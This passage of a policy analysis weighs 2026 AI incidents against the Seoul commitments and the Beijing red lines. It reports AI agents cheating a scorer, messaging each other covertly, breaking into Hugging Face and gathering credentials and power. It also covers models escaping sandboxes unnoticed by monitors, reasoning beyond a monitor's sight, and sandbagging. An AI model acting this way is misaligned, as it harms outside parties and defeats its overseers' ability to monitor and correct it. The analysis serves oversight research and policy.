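This is the best case for the Seoul approach. The companies had set thresholds in advance, treated inconclusive evidence as a reason for caution, and acted before the public could use the models, although the Seoul commitments would have let them interpret the doubt in their own favour. The weak point is the safeguards. According to MLex, every model AISI had tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round safeguards. It therefore matters a good deal how much harder the new filters make it to get help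 with a weapon, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies say about that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack practice targets inside isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible for what followed.

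OpenAI invited investigators from METR and the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used AI to go through much of the material, and let OpenAI redact their report. They wrote that, apart from what they noted in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

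Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack did not improve their scores.

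Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part for that reason. Others had doubts but carried on, in one case because another agent had sent a message saying "GO".

OpenAI could have stopped the intrusion sooner. The agents first left messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. But the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Instead, an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

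The Beijing line forbids any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The attack was autonomous in any ordinary sense, and OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its staff had told the agents to hack practice targets and had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards, but the agents chose a real company, broke in and divided up the work.

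The harm is harder to judge. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and data the company offers the public. According to OpenAI's fuller account, published six weeks later, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They also got into an application that a customer was running on another company's cloud platform, Modal. Fortune (2026) noted that Modal had confirmed it was affected. None of these accounts gives a figure for the losses. Hugging Face must have spent a good deal on the investigation and repairs, but the known damage falls short of what most people would call "serious financial losses".

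However, the scientists drew the line at ability, so an AI system can cross it without causing the losses. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so they could presumably have deleted or stolen far more than they did. They seem to have held back mainly because they were only looking for clues about a test. AI systems have therefore very probably crossed the cyberattack line, although the incident did limited damage.

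The Beijing red lines cover this system even though OpenAI never released it, because they apply to systems in development as well as to released ones. OpenAI's best reply would be that its public products are different systems. When it repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, which is good evidence that mitigations work.

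There have been other such failures. According to The Decoder, METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar incident in the institute's own tests, reported in August, in which agents with internet access took "sustained action against real people" that was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

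Anthropic had been more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, three months before the break-in. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave only selected organisations access, so that they could secure their software. Air and colleagues mention that the model had found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment). In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

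Restricting a system's release does not change whether it crosses the Beijing red line, which rules out the system itself, but it is a fair example of the reasoning behind the Seoul thresholds. It is also close to what the scientists recommended in London that same month.

### Power-seeking

The Hugging Face incident is also the clearest evidence on the power-seeking line, which forbids an AI system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The agents collected passwords and administrator rights, first at Hugging Face and then at OpenAI, where they gained full control of a group of research computers. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and started gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the agents as a group.

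The agents also gained influence over one another. METR found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Other agents accepted its tasks and passed parts of them on. Some risked failing their own tests to produce information for the group.

"Unduly" is vague, but it applies fairly clearly here, because nobody had authorised the agents to take over another company's servers, let alone their own developer's. The agents were trying to pass a test, but the scientists made no exception for power sought as a means to another goal. Such an exception would be a bad one, because access to more computers is useful for almost any goal, and an agent's motive doesn't change what it has taken over.

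The verdict is firmest on the power-seeking line, because it forbids conduct and OpenAI has records of that conduct. This line had looked like the hardest of the five to apply.

The agents did gain power, but it was brief and limited, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they planned to keep it. None of the leading companies had a threshold for power-seeking, so none had decided in advance how to respond. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task proves impossible, stay within their original permissions and distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

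### Deception

To cross the deception line, a system must "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how able or likely it is to cross one of the other lines. The Hugging Face agents tried something like this. Their scores on the hacking test were evidence of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they tried to fool the scorer into giving them passes they hadn't earned. If they had succeeded, OpenAI would have thought them better at the set tasks than they were. The scientists were presumably worried about systems that hide their abilities, but their wording also covers exaggeration.

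The attempt failed, and the agents made only small efforts to falsify the record of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false output, but all the falsifications they saw were tests that a reader could easily spot. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". For about two months, OpenAI misunderstood what its agents were doing, which matters because the Beijing line doesn't require intent. But much of that misunderstanding came from poor communication within the company.

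AISI's research on monitoring is more worrying for the future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, models used to write out their reasoning on hard problems, so a monitor could read it. According to a summary of the results by the news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not write out its working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

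AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of its test runs. If it refused at that rate in the weakest sandbox, unnoticed escapes made up only about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

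None of this crosses the deception line. The models were following instructions, and they got past a monitoring program rather than a designer or regulator. A 45% success rate also falls short of "consistently". By December 2025, AISI had found that models can deliberately underperform in tests when told to, but CMS reports no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously.

Successful deception leaves little evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. A model that consistently hid such an ability would look the same as one that lacked it. The lack of evidence that this red line has been crossed is therefore less reassuring than it would be for the line on cyberattacks, which victims usually notice eventually.

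It also affects OpenAI's main remedy. Since the break-in, OpenAI has required software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. This monitoring would have caught the July agents, who wrote down what they were doing in great detail. It will work less well on models that can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) shows that newer models increasingly can.

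### The pauses of 2026

Two companies stopped or delayed some of their work on frontier models in the second half of 2026:

| Company | When | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August | To improve security and alignment after the break-in |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
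| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | The start of training for its next model, until January; general release of new frontier models | To improve security, alignment and filters against misuse |

OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, and Amodei announced Anthropic's in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks.

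None of the stated reasons is a Seoul threshold, and OpenAI's account of the August pause does not mention Seoul. A threshold may still have played an indirect part. OpenAI separately cited the abilities of Astra, which may have reached the Critical level for hacking, as a reason for strengthening its safeguards. The framework OpenAI uses to keep its Seoul promise therefore probably influenced its response, but OpenAI did not say that training had to stop because a model had reached a threshold.

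In substance, the pauses are close to what the companies promised in Seoul. The companies found that their safeguards were not good enough for their models and stopped until they could improve them. Anthropic's decision to hold back new models until its filters are better is almost exactly what the fourth commitment calls for.

Others cannot rely on companies to stop in this way. OpenAI decided as events unfolded when to stop and what to do before starting again. Anthropic stopped nine months after dropping its promise to do so, which shows that a company can be more careful than its policy requires, but it could have carried on without breaking its current policy.

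The August pause also came only after the incident that led to it. Neither thresholds for release nor the frameworks that the ministers planned in Seoul would have prevented the incident, because the main model was for internal use only. OpenAI learned from the break-in that it needed to monitor training and testing much more closely, and it now does.

No company has treated any of these dangers as a reason never to build such a system. OpenAI came closest when it quarantined the weights of the model that led the attack. But it kept developing other models with advanced hacking abilities, and it expects open-source models to reach a similar level soon, in which case a ban at one company would achieve little.

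The British government has chosen a softer response than a ban. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, AISI warned that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that dangers were now appearing during development. It offered to help companies develop best practice that might later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".
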